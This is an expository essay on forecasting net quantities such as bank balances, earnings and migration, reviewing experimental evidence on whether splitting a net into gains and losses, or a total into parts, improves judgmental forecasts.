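In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 students in a graduate course at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. The students, who had all taken calculus, had to say when the most people entered, when the most people left, and when the store held the most and the fewest people. This takes no calculation. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest at minute 13, where the two lines cross. After that it loses more people than it had gained, so it is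 emptiest at the end.

About 95 percent of the students read the two lines correctly, but only 44 percent could tell when the store was fullest and 31 percent when it was emptiest. The researchers then tried a series of changes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the two harder questions.

| Version of the task | Students | Fullest | Emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, line graph | 173, MIT course | 44% | 31% |
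| 12 minutes, line graph | 63, MIT course | 52% | 41% |
| 12 minutes, bar graph | 64, MIT course | 69% | 55% |
| 12 minutes, table of numbers | 78, MIT course | 54% | 45% |
| 12 minutes, written out in words | 59, MIT course | 47% | 42% |
| 30 minutes, people in a store | 18, Carnegie Mellon | 22% | 17% |
| 30 minutes, water in a bathtub | 13, Carnegie Mellon | 23% | 31% |
| 30 minutes, distance between two cars | 16, Carnegie Mellon | 38% | 31% |
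| 30 minutes, free to leave once correct | 32, George Mason | 16% | 13% |

None of these changes made a clear difference. The bar graph came closest, but its advantage over the line graph could easily be due to chance. The George Mason students could save most of an hour by answering correctly, yet on their first attempt they did no better than classmates without that incentive. Even when the experimenters told them which answers were wrong, some never succeeded, and those who did needed 4.6 attempts on average.

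In the MIT group, 29 percent wrongly said the store was fullest at minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Only 3.5 percent chose the minute when the most people entered. Most of those who erred had therefore considered both arrivals and departures, but mistook the minute with the largest net for the minute with the largest total. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a total follows the same pattern as its flows. Wells's article describes the finding as a tendency to focus too much on inflows, which fits expense neglect better than it fits these answers.

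An even simpler task produced the same confusion. Thirty-seven students had to write down how many people were in a store after each of five minutes, if it started empty and ten people entered and five left every minute. Nearly half got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, the net change for each minute, instead of the totals, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

In the last experiment, 282 MIT students drew the number of people in the store from graphs of the flows. Overall, 54 percent drew the right shape, but the share ranged from 83 percent for constant flows to 19 percent for the hardest pattern. Of the wrong drawings, 71 percent copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. For one pattern, some errors do resemble neglect of losses. The number of people entering was rising, but more people left than entered almost throughout. About 18 percent of the students who saw this pattern drew a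 line shaped like the inflow, as if the store were filling up.

Training might help, as many people argue, but Sterman (2010) described the evidence as scant. According to a review in *Consumer Responses to Income Versus Balance Information*, people in later studies still do poorly when prompted to convert flows into stocks, and improvement may take specialized training or thinking aloud.

Forecasters risk this error when the question is about a level and the evidence is about a net. British net migration fell steeply but was still positive in the year to June 2026, so migration was still adding to the population, only more slowly. A person using the correlation heuristic would expect the migrant contribution to the population to shrink along with the net. Government debt likewise keeps rising while the deficit falls, and shrinks only when there is a surplus. Splitting the net into gains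 and losses does not prevent the error, because these students already had both. The forecaster has to start from a known level and add the net for each period.

### Forecasting from a record of past nets

The spare-money studies asked people to imagine a change in their finances, and the store tasks asked them to read a graph. Forecasters often have better information, because they can see the net's past values. A direct estimate based on those values may have little bias that splitting could remove.

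Suppose someone has recorded their bank balance at the end of each month for two years. Each monthly change is a past net, and it already includes car insurance, presents and other expenses the person might forget to list. If the changes average £190, with a standard deviation of £160 and no trend, and next month is like the others, a forecast of £190 has almost no bias and a random error of about £163. If the same person could forecast income with a random error of £100 and expenses with a random error of £200, and the errors were unrelated, subtracting one forecast from the other would give a net with a random error of £224. By the break-even test, the two errors would need a correlation of about 0.58 for the separate forecasts to do as well as the direct one.

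The record is less useful when something changes. If the person now expects £300 more income and £250 more in expenses, the record's £190 is £50 too low. But adjusting it by feel can be worse. With expenses weighted as in the earlier illustration, the person would add £214 instead of £50, and the forecast of £404 would be £164 too high. With that weighting, leaving the record alone is more accurate than adjusting it by feel whenever the rise in income is between about a third of the rise in expenses and 1.65 times as large. The best forecast is still £240, which comes from subtracting the rise in expenses from the rise in income and adding the result to the record.

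People don't always consult a record that reflects both gains and losses. *Consumer Responses to Income Versus Balance Information* reports a small survey in which 100 people explained how they decide what they can spend. A third relied mostly on their paycheck, 27 percent mostly on their bank balance and 31 percent on both. Unlike a paycheck, a bank balance reflects past spending as well as income.

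Even people who look at their balance may misuse it. In one of the paper's experiments, 499 people saw a bank statement for a month in which $4,000 of income and $1,450 of expenses took an account from $1,075 to $3,625. Some saw the deposits and withdrawals, and others saw only the balances. They then chose between a $300 car repair and a $1,200 service, which cost more than one $1,000 paycheck but much less than the balance. Overall, the paper finds that people tend to treat whichever figure they attend to as the amount they have available. Neither the paycheck nor the balance is the month's net, which was $2,550. To get a record of nets from a bank account, a forecaster has to subtract each month's balance from the next month's.

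The record also has to be long enough to include annual bills, and it has to measure the right net. For example, moving money into a pension lowers a bank balance but isn't an expense in the usual sense. A long record can also mislead if the conditions behind it no longer hold. A forecast of British net migration for the year to June 2026 based on its level in early 2023 would have been more than 800,000 too high.

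## Experiments on splitting earnings forecasts

Researchers have tested splitting more directly on earnings than on any other net quantity that people forecast by judgment. The three main experiments each split something different, and none made the obvious comparison between people who forecast earnings in one step and people who forecast revenue and costs.

Hewitt (2007), in *Using cognitive load theory to explain the accrual anomaly*, studied whether analysts and nonprofessional investors forecast earnings better when they break the task into operating cash flow and accruals, the non-cash part of earnings. These components sum to earnings, but they are not gains and losses. Chen, Rennekamp and Zhou (2015), in *The effects of forecast type and performance-based incentives*, compared split and aggregate forecasts in an abstract experiment that used an SAT-type test, which has no revenue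 or costs. In the experiment by Gong, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Unpacking analyst forecast bias*, all participants forecast earnings per share as a single number. Some updated their forecasts after each of four announcements, and the rest updated once, after reading all four.

So these experiments are evidence about how people judge things in pieces, and only indirectly about subtraction.

### Why the parts can predict more than the total

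A company that delivers £100 of goods in December and gets paid in January counts the £100 in this year's earnings but not in this year's cash flow. The £100 is an accrual. Accruals can also be negative. Electricity that the company has used but not yet paid for lowers this year's earnings but not its cash flow.

Accruals tend to be less persistent than cash flow, meaning a smaller share of this year's figure carries over into next year's earnings. One reason is that accruals depend on estimates. For example, if a company counts a £100 sale in its earnings before the customer pays, and the customer never does, it has to take the £100 out of a later year's earnings.

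Suppose 80 percent of cash flow and 60 percent of accruals carry over to the next year, and two companies each earn £100 million. The first has cash flow of 120 and accruals of −20, so its expected earnings are 96 − 12 = 84. The second has cash flow of 60 and accruals of 40, so its expected earnings are 48 + 24 = 72. Someone who knows only total earnings has to give both companies the same forecast. A forecast of 78 would be 6 too low for the first company and 6 too high for the second.

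In symbols, let C be cash flow, A accruals and E = C + A earnings, and let p and q be the shares of C and A that carry over. Expected earnings next year are

pC + qA = qE + (p − q)C

If p equals q, the last term is zero and the total is all the forecaster needs. Accounting researchers call a difference between p and q differential persistence. The further apart p and q are, the more accuracy a forecaster loses by looking only at the total.

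Gains and losses can also persist at different rates. If a share p of gains G and a share q of losses L carry over, the next net is pG − qL, which equals qN + (p − q)G, where N is the current net. With revenue of 100 and costs of 95, the net falls from 5 to 4.5 if 90 percent of both carries over. It rises to 9.5 if 95 percent of revenue but only 90 percent of costs carries over, perhaps because some of the costs were for a one-off office move. With revenue of 6 and costs of 1, the same change in p raises the forecast only from 4.5 to 4.8. Differences in persistence therefore matter most when the gross-to-net ratio is high, which is also when errors in forecasting the parts most distort the net forecast.

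A forecaster can use this information without making two forecasts, but they do have to look at the parts. For example, someone who knows about the office move can raise their direct estimate of next year's earnings.

In *Firm-specific estimates of differential persistence and their incremental usefulness*, Call, Hewitt and colleagues tested a statistical model that estimated separate persistence rates for each company's cash flow and accruals. On data not used to fit it, the model added useful information beyond the best models that apply the same rates to every company. Unlike the model, a person making a forecast has to notice the parts and then weigh them sensibly.

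### Getting people to use the parts

People find it hard to allow for differences in persistence when they forecast earnings. In Hewitt's study, both analysts and nonprofessional investors made less accurate forecasts when cash flow and accruals differed in persistence than when the two were equally persistent. A trading strategy that exploits investors' failure to allow for this difference earned abnormally high returns for years. This pattern, known as the accrual anomaly, has weakened considerably since 2002.

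Hewitt explains the difficulty with cognitive load theory, which distinguishes the demands a task itself places on attention (intrinsic load) from those created by the way information is laid out (extraneous load). Here, the intrinsic load comes from keeping track of two components that carry over at different rates. Forecasts became more accurate only when people attended to the components and also received the figures in a format that was easy to process, so a forecaster who works through both components from a confusing report may gain nothing.

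Most companies' cash flow statements start with net income and then undo the accruals, which can be confusing. If earnings of 100 included accruals of 40, the statement runs 100 − 40 = 60, so an item that raised earnings appears with a minus sign. *The effects of financial statement and informational complexity* describes an experiment in which forecasters made smaller errors, and disagreed less, when the statement started with cash flow and added accruals to reach earnings, 60 + 40 = 100. They also did better when cash flow and accruals had the same sign than when their signs differed, as they usually do at real companies. The participants forecast cash flow, not earnings, but anyone forecasting a net quantity faces a similar difficulty, because one part is always subtracted from the other.

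The direct method of presenting cash flow lists the cash a company received and the cash it paid out, which is the closest a cash flow statement comes to showing gains and losses. Whether it helps forecasters depends on what is in the accounts. In *The Effect of Cash Flow Presentation Method on Investors’ Forecast*, investors forecast cash flow more accurately from the indirect method, which starts with net income, when the company had recorded one-off expenses that it had not yet paid.

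People can give too little weight to the components of earnings when they also see the total, even if the components are clearly listed. In an experiment by He, Kuang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making*, participants reviewed a subsidiary's past results and judged its prospects. Net income was the same for everyone, but in one version it came mainly from sources likely to continue, and in the other temporary income boosted it. The researchers told some participants that they would be evaluated on how they carried out the task, and others that they would be evaluated on how their judgment served the company's objectives. Participants evaluated on the company's objectives rated the subsidiary's prospects higher when the income was likely to continue. Those evaluated on how they carried out the task distinguished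 less between the two versions, although they had the same figures.

He and colleagues argue that people who focus on following the right steps attend to whatever stands out, and that the bottom line stands out. In their other experiment, participants in the process group also forecast higher profits when they saw the same past figures in smaller units, which made the numbers look bigger. This is a slight problem for anyone who hopes to improve forecasts by giving people a procedure, because forecasters who expect to be graded on whether they filled in every box may pay less attention to what the entries imply.

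In the experiment in *Disaggregating management forecasts to reduce investors' susceptibility to earnings fixation*, some investors first saw a management forecast of earnings with its components, and others saw a forecast of earnings alone. When the company later announced its results, the first group fixated less on total earnings, treating it as one of several figures of similar importance. These investors were reading a forecast someone else had split, so the result is more about attention than about whether splitting makes forecasts more accurate.

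### Forecasters who want a high number

In the experiments so far, forecasters had no particular reason to prefer one answer. Chen and colleagues varied this in an experiment with four groups. Participants prepared either a split or an aggregate forecast, and their pay either depended on performance or did not.

Compared with aggregate forecasts, split forecasts improved accuracy more among people without performance pay and increased optimism more among people with it. Both results are differences in the effect of splitting between the two groups, so they don't imply that splitting made people with performance pay less accurate overall.

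Chen and colleagues treat the bias as unintentional motivated reasoning, in which people who prefer one conclusion look harder for evidence that supports it and are quicker to accept it. Hales (2015), in *Discussion of “The effects of forecast type and performance-based incentives”*, treats forecasting, motivated reasoning and disaggregation as interrelated themes, and proposes further research on both the psychology and the economics of disaggregation. The economics could matter a good deal outside the laboratory. The experiment used an SAT-type test, whereas in a company's budget round a manager who forecasts high may win more money or be given a harder target.

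Splitting a forecast could add optimism without any single judgment looking unreasonable. Suppose a total has four parts, each with a random error of 10, and the errors are unrelated. The variances add, so the random error of the total is 20. A forecaster who likes high numbers might let every estimate drift up by half its random error, which nobody would notice. If they estimate the total directly, it will be 10 too high. If they estimate the four parts, each will be 5 too high and the sum will be 20 too high.

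With this kind of optimism, splitting a forecast into n equal parts makes the bias √n times as large. For a net with equally uncertain gains and losses, the bias is about 1.4 times as large, because optimistic errors in the two parts add up. Splitting the gains and losses into more items increases it further. This assumes that the forecaster decides what is reasonable one part at a time. A forecaster who also checked the total against past totals would probably catch some of the bias.

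### Updating after each piece of news

Gong and colleagues created a preference for high numbers in a different way. They asked 97 financial analysts to forecast the 2021 earnings per share of a fictional hotel company. Each analyst read about the company's finances and saw that the consensus forecast had been $1.48. About half were told that they had recently rated the stock a "strong buy", and the others that they had rated it "neutral". The analysts made a first forecast, then read four announcements from the company's management in random order. Some analysts revised their forecast after each announcement, and the others revised it once at the end. The only payment was a $10 coupon, so any optimism had to come from the rating.

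| Rating the analysts had supposedly given | First forecast | Final forecast, revised after each announcement | Final forecast, revised once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | $1.54 | $1.452 | $1.413 |
| Neutral | $1.49 | $1.353 | $1.358 |

Strong-buy analysts who revised in steps made final forecasts 3.9 cents higher, or about 3 percent, than those who did not. The method made almost no difference for neutral analysts.

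All four groups cut their forecasts after reading the announcements. The strong-buy analysts who revised in steps cut theirs least, by about 9 cents, compared with 13 or 14 for the others. The first forecasts are averages for each rating, so the two strong-buy groups may not have started at exactly the same point. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favor information that fits what one already believes. Responding to each of the four announcements separately gives an optimistic analyst more chances to play down bad news.

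Alternatively, people who revise in steps may simply stay close to the last number they wrote down. That can't be the whole explanation, because the neutral analysts who revised in steps cut their forecasts as much as those who revised once. But the researchers recorded the forecasts and not how the analysts read the announcements, so confirmation bias remains an interpretation.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper's wording suggests. The key test, of whether the method of updating mattered more for strong-buy analysts than for neutral ones, gave a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold. A second test gave a p-value below 0.01, but it compared the strong-buy analysts who revised in steps with the average of the other three groups. Two of those groups were neutral analysts, who forecast lower anyway, so about half of the gap would have remained even if the method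 had made no difference.

Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives an average of $1.415 for everyone who revised in steps, but the two groups of 24 who did so averaged $1.452 and $1.353, for a combined average of about $1.40. It also reports that its model explains 82 percent of the variation in forecasts, but its sums of squares imply about 27 percent. These may be slips in the write-up, but the effect is only 4 cents, so even small errors could matter.

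Nobody can say which group was more accurate, because the hotel company is fictional. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a higher forecast isn't necessarily biased. If the company had earned $1.50, the stepwise optimists would have been closest.

Among the strong-buy analysts, the more experienced were less affected by the method of updating. However, the analysts rated their own experience at 4.72 out of 5 on average, so the comparison is mostly between analysts who called themselves experienced and those who called themselves very experienced.

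The experiment gives people who forecast nets a reason to be careful about procedure. Forecasters naturally revise whenever something happens, and someone who splits a net has at least two numbers to revise each time. Expense neglect may give them another reason to dwell on the good news.

### Splitting when other people can see the parts

The optimists in these experiments worked alone. In a company, other people can often see the parts of a forecast, which may restrain optimism. *The Folly of Forecasting* examines a manufacturer that began requiring its sales managers to break down demand forecasts by source of demand. Total demand is a sum, not a net quantity, but the managers had an obvious motive to exaggerate, because production planners used their forecasts to decide how much to make.

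After the change, the forecasts had smaller errors and less upward bias, and the company's stocks of finished goods improved without an increase in costly changes to production plans. *Demand Forecasts in Organizational Planning*, published in Strategic Finance, describes the expected mechanism, which is that sales managers will avoid inflating forecasts if planners can see the forecast for each source of demand. A manager can pad a single total without giving a reason, but planners are likely to question a large order forecast for a particular customer.

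The improvement from splitting did not extend to products whose production was limited by scarce resources, where the desire to bias the forecast upward is greatest, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. A manager who fears getting too little of a scarce product has a strong reason to overstate demand for it, regardless of what the planners can see.

Unlike the laboratory studies, this evidence comes from a real company's sales. But it compares one company before and after a change, so other things that happened at the same time may account for some of the improvement.

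### Analysts who also forecast cash flow

Stock analysts' published forecasts allow a comparison similar to Hewitt's experiment. Some analysts publish a forecast of a company's operating cash flow alongside their earnings forecast. These earnings forecasts are on average more accurate than those published without a cash flow forecast, and they reflect a better understanding of what this year's earnings imply for next year's.

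One explanation is that an analyst who forecasts a company's whole set of accounts has to make them fit together, so that the interest cost, for example, matches the debt. The advantage is small, about 0.6 percent of the average error for the same company in the same year, although that is probably a low estimate.

These analysts chose their own methods, and the better ones may be more likely to publish cash flow forecasts. Analysts with more accurate cash flow forecasts are less likely to lose their jobs, so they have a reason to publish only when they expect to be accurate. The advantage remains when the same analyst's forecasts for different companies are compared, which controls for general ability. But analysts also choose the companies for which they publish cash flow forecasts, and Bilinski found that they do not publish them when a company's earnings are of low quality. Investors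 need cash flow forecasts most at such companies, but the forecasts depend on estimates of accruals, which are harder to make when earnings quality is low. An analyst who publishes cash flow forecasts only where accruals are easy to estimate will look better at forecasting for those companies.

Comparing analysts who follow the same company in the same year deals with that problem but brings back the differences between analysts. Neither comparison rules out a third possibility, that analysts publish cash flow forecasts for the companies they have studied most closely, whose earnings they would have forecast well anyway.

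Some cash flow forecasts may not be separate estimates. An analyst can forecast earnings first, add back depreciation and publish the result as cash flow. In that case the split did not affect the earnings forecast, because the analyst had already finished it.

The field evidence is therefore compatible with a benefit from splitting but can't establish one, and the experiments suggest that any benefit depends on the forecaster. Splitting gives forecasters with no stake in the answer more information to use, as long as they can see how each part carries forward into future earnings, but it gives those who want a high number more places to be optimistic.

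## Evidence from products, sums and subquestions

The earnings experiments don't show how well people do when they judge the parts of a quantity and combine them by arithmetic. Researchers have tested this mostly on products and sums. In 2026 they also tested whether language models forecast better after working through smaller questions. Most of these results need some adapting before they apply to a net quantity, and a few don't apply at all.

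### Large numbers built by multiplying

MacGregor and Armstrong asked 280 people in Oregon to estimate ten quantities, from the circumference of a half-dollar coin to the world's annual wheat harvest. Some guessed each number directly. Others estimated several factors that the researchers had specified, whose product was the answer. The two groups made 1,078 estimates.

The researchers scored each estimate by its error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the right answer or the right answer divided by the estimate, whichever is larger. If the right answer is 24 million, guesses of 12 million and 48 million both have a ratio of 2, and a perfect guess has a ratio of 1. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's error ratios, which is less affected by extreme guesses than an ordinary average.

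| Quantity (US unless stated) | Right answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
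| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's pants made in a year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large numbers, although the gains for shoes and pants could easily be due to chance. It increased the error for three of the four smaller numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but their figure of 19.78 is the median difference between the direct and split error ratios (such as 33.88 − 1.70), not a multiple. The direct error ratio was typically about four times the split one, ranging from 0.7 times for TV Guide to 50 times for car accidents.

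For car accidents, splitting mainly removed bias. Three quarters of the direct guesses were below about 1.5 million, when the right answer was 24.1 million. The middle half of the split estimates ran from 1.2 million to 63 million, a wider range but one that included the right answer. For wheat, splitting mainly removed random error. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 15 million bushels to 30 billion, a 2,000-fold range, and splitting cut that to about eightfold.

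The split estimates of Argentine immigration went wrong because they started from the population of the United States, which people typically got wrong by a factor of about two, and because each of the other parts was as uncertain as the number they were trying to find. The middle half of the split estimates ranged from 4,000 to 550,000, compared with 2,000 to 20,000 for the direct guesses. Splitting a small net quantity has the same drawback, because the forecaster has to estimate two large numbers instead of one small one.

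MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalyzed two earlier experiments, from 1975 and 1988, that had seemed to favor splitting in general. On six large and uncertain quantities from 1988, such as the amount of mail that post offices handled, splitting reduced the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. On three such quantities from 1975, the ratio fell from 18.0 to 5.7. On five smaller and more familiar quantities from 1988, such as the number of US physicians, it rose from 1.8 to 2.3, and on the one remaining 1975 problem it fell from 5.4 to 2.3. They grouped these problems when the results were already known, so their own experiment is the better test. The 1988 ratios compare the group's average estimate with the right answer, and averaging cancels most of the individual scatter. A ratio of 99.3 therefore means that the group shared a large bias, which splitting reduced and asking more people would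 not have removed.

MacGregor and Armstrong started from three conditions for decomposition to succeed: a target that is hard to estimate, parts with smaller relative errors than the target, and errors in the parts that are not strongly and positively correlated. Only the first applies unchanged to a net quantity. The second changes because the errors in a net's parts have to be compared in the net's own units, and the third changes because a positive correlation between those errors helps.

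### Why the gain on large numbers rarely reaches a net

Splitting helped people in these experiments make estimates of roughly the right size, but estimating a net usually requires far more precision. The large number that people estimated best by splitting was the area of the United States, and even those estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.7. Overestimating British arrivals in the year to June 2026 by that factor would mean an error of more than 500,000 people, when net migration was 77,000.

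MacGregor and Armstrong also asked people for the probability that each estimate was within 10 percent of the right answer. People who guessed directly expected 38.9 percent of their estimates to be that close, and 10.9 percent were. People who split the problem into parts expected 32.6 percent, and 9.0 percent were. So splitting made people slightly less overconfident but did not make their estimates more likely to be close. In the British migration figures, a 10 percent error in either immigration or emigration is about as large as the net.

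Suppose someone wants to estimate how much a country of 50 million people grew last year through births and deaths. If people live for about 80 years, there should be about 50 million / 80 = 625,000 births a year. Splitting works well for this estimate, but the same reasoning gives 625,000 deaths, and so a net of zero. If there were actually 700,000 births and 600,000 deaths, the two estimates are only 11 percent too low and 4 percent too high, but the net estimate misses all 100,000 of the growth.

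The gain from breaking up large numbers carries over when the net is large and unfamiliar and its parts are easier to judge. A person with no idea what a national government borrows in a year might get closer by estimating tax and spending per person, multiplying both by the population, and subtracting. The gross-to-net ratio must be low enough that errors in the parts don't swamp the net. Even then, the researchers' numbers don't apply directly, because the error ratio can't be used when the estimate has the wrong sign.

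Some advice on splitting leaves these limits out. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, recommend splitting as a general guideline and report that it reduced error by an average of 35 percent across 13 comparisons. They also say they found no study in which following any of their guidelines harmed accuracy. Armstrong's own experiment with MacGregor seems to be a counterexample, since splitting raised the error for four of ten quantities. The guideline is to split in the way that makes the best use of knowledge, which could be read as excluding such cases, but forecasters would then need a way to recognize them in advance. Armstrong and colleagues also cite a 2001 review by MacGregor, in which splitting cut the median error ratio by 36, 50 and 67 percent in three studies. These are the 1975, 1988 and 1994 experiments described above, so they are not additional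 evidence.

### Sums in statistical forecasts

Adding up forecasts of the parts usually works well in statistical forecasting. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a 1992 study paired 178 monthly series from a forecasting competition in every possible way and forecast each pair's total by exponential smoothing, which keeps adjusting the forecast towards the latest figure. Adding separate forecasts of the two series was more accurate than forecasting their total directly for 74 percent of the pairs. In another study, a model of US air travel that added up forecasts for 179 airports had about half the error of a model of the national total.

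Most of the pairs in the first study were unrelated, whereas the gains and losses in a net are usually related. The airport forecasts benefited from local information, which a forecaster of a net can also use. But the errors in 179 forecasts have many chances to offset each other in the total, while the errors in a net have only one.

Suppose a project has ten tasks of 100 hours each, and the estimate for each is off by 30 hours, with unrelated errors. The total is 1,000 hours with an error of about 95, or 9.5 percent. Now suppose the client will pay for 900 hours, estimated from nine such tasks with an error of 90, or 10 percent. The difference is 100 hours with an error of about 131, so its percentage error is far larger than the 30 percent on a single task.

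### People forecasting a total

People add their own errors to those in the data. *The Sum and Its Parts* reports two studies of this, the first with 597 students. Participants saw 80 periods of past demand and then forecast the next period, 30 times in a row. Some saw only the total for two products and forecast it directly. Others forecast each product, and the researchers added the two forecasts. Either one person forecast both products or two people forecast one each.

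Demand for each product changed in two ways. Some changes were lasting, as when a new housing estate brings a shop more customers, and some were temporary, as when a hot weekend sells more ice cream. The best forecast moves from the old forecast part of the way towards the latest figure. The right fraction is

α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

where W is the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the temporary ones. In the experiment the two variances were equal for each product, so W was 1 and the best forecaster of a single product would move 62 percent of the way.

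The researchers then varied how the two products moved together. They set the correlation between the lasting changes, ρc, and the correlation between the temporary ones, ρn, each at 0, 0.95 or −0.95. For the total, W is multiplied by (1 + ρc) / (1 + ρn). When the lasting changes tend to go in the same direction (ρc = 0.95) and the temporary ones in opposite directions (ρn = −0.95), the temporary changes nearly cancel out in the total, so a forecaster should move 98 percent of the way to each new figure. With the signs reversed, the forecaster should move only 15 percent of the way.

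Two human weaknesses determined which method was more accurate. The first is random judgment error, the scatter in a person's forecasts that their usual way of forecasting does not explain. It grows with the volatility of the figures people see, perhaps because they want their forecasts to look as jagged as the data. When the two products moved in opposite directions, which kept the total steady, the random judgment error was 12 units for people who forecast the total and 81 for people who forecast both products. When the products moved together, which made the total volatile, the error was 78 for people who forecast the total, 66 when one person forecast both products and 45 when two people forecast one each.

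The other weakness is one the researchers call tunnel vision. If lasting changes tend to move two products in the same direction while temporary fluctuations move them in opposite directions, an unexpected rise in both is strong evidence of a lasting change. Participants could see both products and should have used this, but their errors on one product had no significant effect on their forecasts for the other. They moved about 70 percent of the way to each new figure whatever the pattern. People who saw only the total adapted better, though not fully. They moved 82 percent of the way when the correct adjustment was 98 percent, and 42 percent when it was 15 percent.

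### From a sum to a difference

A net is the gains plus the negative of the losses, G + (−L). If gains and losses have a correlation of 0.95, then gains and negative losses have a correlation of −0.95. Every result about a sum therefore applies to a net if we reverse the sign of each correlation. In the formula for α, the multiplier of W becomes (1 − ρc) / (1 − ρn).

The table applies this to the average errors in *The Sum and Its Parts*. The first column describes how a net's gains and losses would have to move to match each pattern. Participants who forecast two products moving in opposite directions are therefore in the row for gains and losses that move together. "Best possible" is the error of the ideal statistical forecast.

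| How gains and losses move | Best possible | Split, one person | Split, two people | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 71 | 84 | 83 | 89 |
| In opposite directions | 98 | 120 | 112 | 124 |
| Together | 18 | 45 | 59 | 19 |
| Lasting changes opposite, temporary together | 60 | 75 | 75 | 71 |
| Lasting changes together, temporary opposite | 71 | 92 | 96 | 86 |

Split forecasts were more accurate in the first two rows, by about 10 percent at most. Direct forecasts were more accurate in the other three, and their error was less than half that of the split forecasts when gains and losses moved together, as a company's revenue and costs usually do. The result for unrelated gains and losses is consistent with the French net-load comparison, in which errors in demand, wind and solar were nearly uncorrelated and splitting was more accurate.

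The third row is compatible with the break-even test, in which a high error correlation favors splitting. When gains and losses move together, the errors from unexpected changes cancel in the split forecast. But the net is also much steadier, so it is easier to forecast directly, and the random judgment errors that people add to each part mostly don't cancel. The researchers show that ideal split and direct forecasts are equally accurate, so the choice wouldn't matter for a computer that could make them.

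When gains and losses moved together, the error was smaller if one person forecast both parts than if two people forecast one each (45 against 59), but it was larger when they moved in opposite directions (120 against 112). In another version, letting participants who forecast both parts also see the combined figure reduced the error in the third row only from 45 to 39, still twice that of the direct forecasts.

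These are inferences from algebra, since no one in the experiment subtracted one quantity from another. People may also forecast costs differently from how they forecast a second product. The third row comes from groups of only 12 to 37 people, and all the rows assume that gains and losses are equally volatile. If costs hardly vary while revenue swings, the net swings too, and a direct forecast has much less of an advantage.

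The pattern held for professionals. The researchers repeated the comparisons in the last two rows with 23 forecasting experts from a large US company, who each used both methods and also received a statistical forecast as a starting point. In both cases, direct forecasts had errors about 12 percent smaller than those made with the other method.

### Software projects estimated whole or by task

In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen studied seven teams at the Norwegian branch of an IT consultancy. Each team estimated the hours for two finished or nearly finished software projects, one as a whole and the other by adding up estimates for its tasks. On the first project, which took 1,340 hours, the average error was 23 percent for the teams that added up task estimates and 45 percent for those that estimated the whole. On the second, which took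 766 hours, the errors were 31 and 55 percent.

On the first project, splitting reduced the random error but left the bias almost unchanged. The task-based estimates averaged 1,406 hours and the whole-project estimates 1,413, both about 5 percent too high. But the whole-project estimates were 540, 1,500 and 2,200 hours, while the task-based ones ranged from 1,054 to 1,920. A manager who could average several teams' estimates would have gained almost nothing from splitting.

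Of the seven teams that estimated a whole project, two could recall a similar project and how long it had taken, and both were within 12 percent. The other five were off by 25 to 109 percent. Jørgensen concludes that software companies should add up estimates of individual tasks unless their estimators know of very similar projects. This advice should carry over well to forecasting a net, where the equivalent of a similar project is a record of past nets under similar conditions. Someone with two years of monthly bank balances has such a record, but someone who has just moved country and changed jobs does not.

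With only seven teams and no statistical tests, the averages could easily change in a larger study. The teams also had about 90 minutes for a task-based estimate and 60 for a whole one, and most of them were used to working by task. The extra time may have mattered, because teams spent nearly half of their discussion in the task-based sessions on understanding what the project required, compared with under a third in the others. Estimating gains and losses separately might likewise help forecasters by making them study the net quantity more closely, even if they then ignored the difference between the two estimates.

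Other evidence on software is mixed. Jørgensen cites a study by Moløkken in which professionals who estimated task by task were more overoptimistic than those who estimated the work as a whole. In *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*, Connolly and Dean asked advanced programming students to estimate their own working times for whole projects and for subtasks. According to Jørgensen's summary, splitting improved accuracy in only one of their two experiments.

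The students also gave a range of possible times, and splitting did not improve these ranges. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1 percent tails, where almost none should have. This casts doubt on splitting as a way to get a realistic range for a net. If the range for each part is far too narrow, the range for the net will be too narrow as well, and when the net is near zero, its range may wrongly exclude the opposite sign.

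### Splitting an ordering decision

In the studies described so far, all the parts were quantities of the same kind. Lee and Siemsen (2017), in *Task Decomposition and Newsvendor Decision Making*, split a decision into different kinds of judgment. Their participants played a newsvendor, who must order stock before knowing demand and loses money on anything unsold. Some chose an order quantity directly, while others gave a forecast of demand, an estimate of its uncertainty, and a service level, which is their target probability of having enough stock.

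The best service level depends on prices. If a paper costs 60p and sells for £1, each missed sale loses 40p of profit and each unsold paper loses 60p. The best service level, called the critical ratio, is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6), or 40 percent. If expected demand is 100 with a standard deviation of 30, the best order is about 92 papers. Choosing a service level of 60 percent instead would raise the order to about 108.

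Across three experiments, Lee and Siemsen found that splitting the decision could improve results, with two exceptions. When the critical ratio was below 50 percent, people tended to set the service level too high, as in the example. When demand was very uncertain, their random judgment errors became large enough to offset the benefit. Splitting helped in a wider range of conditions when people also received suggested quantities.

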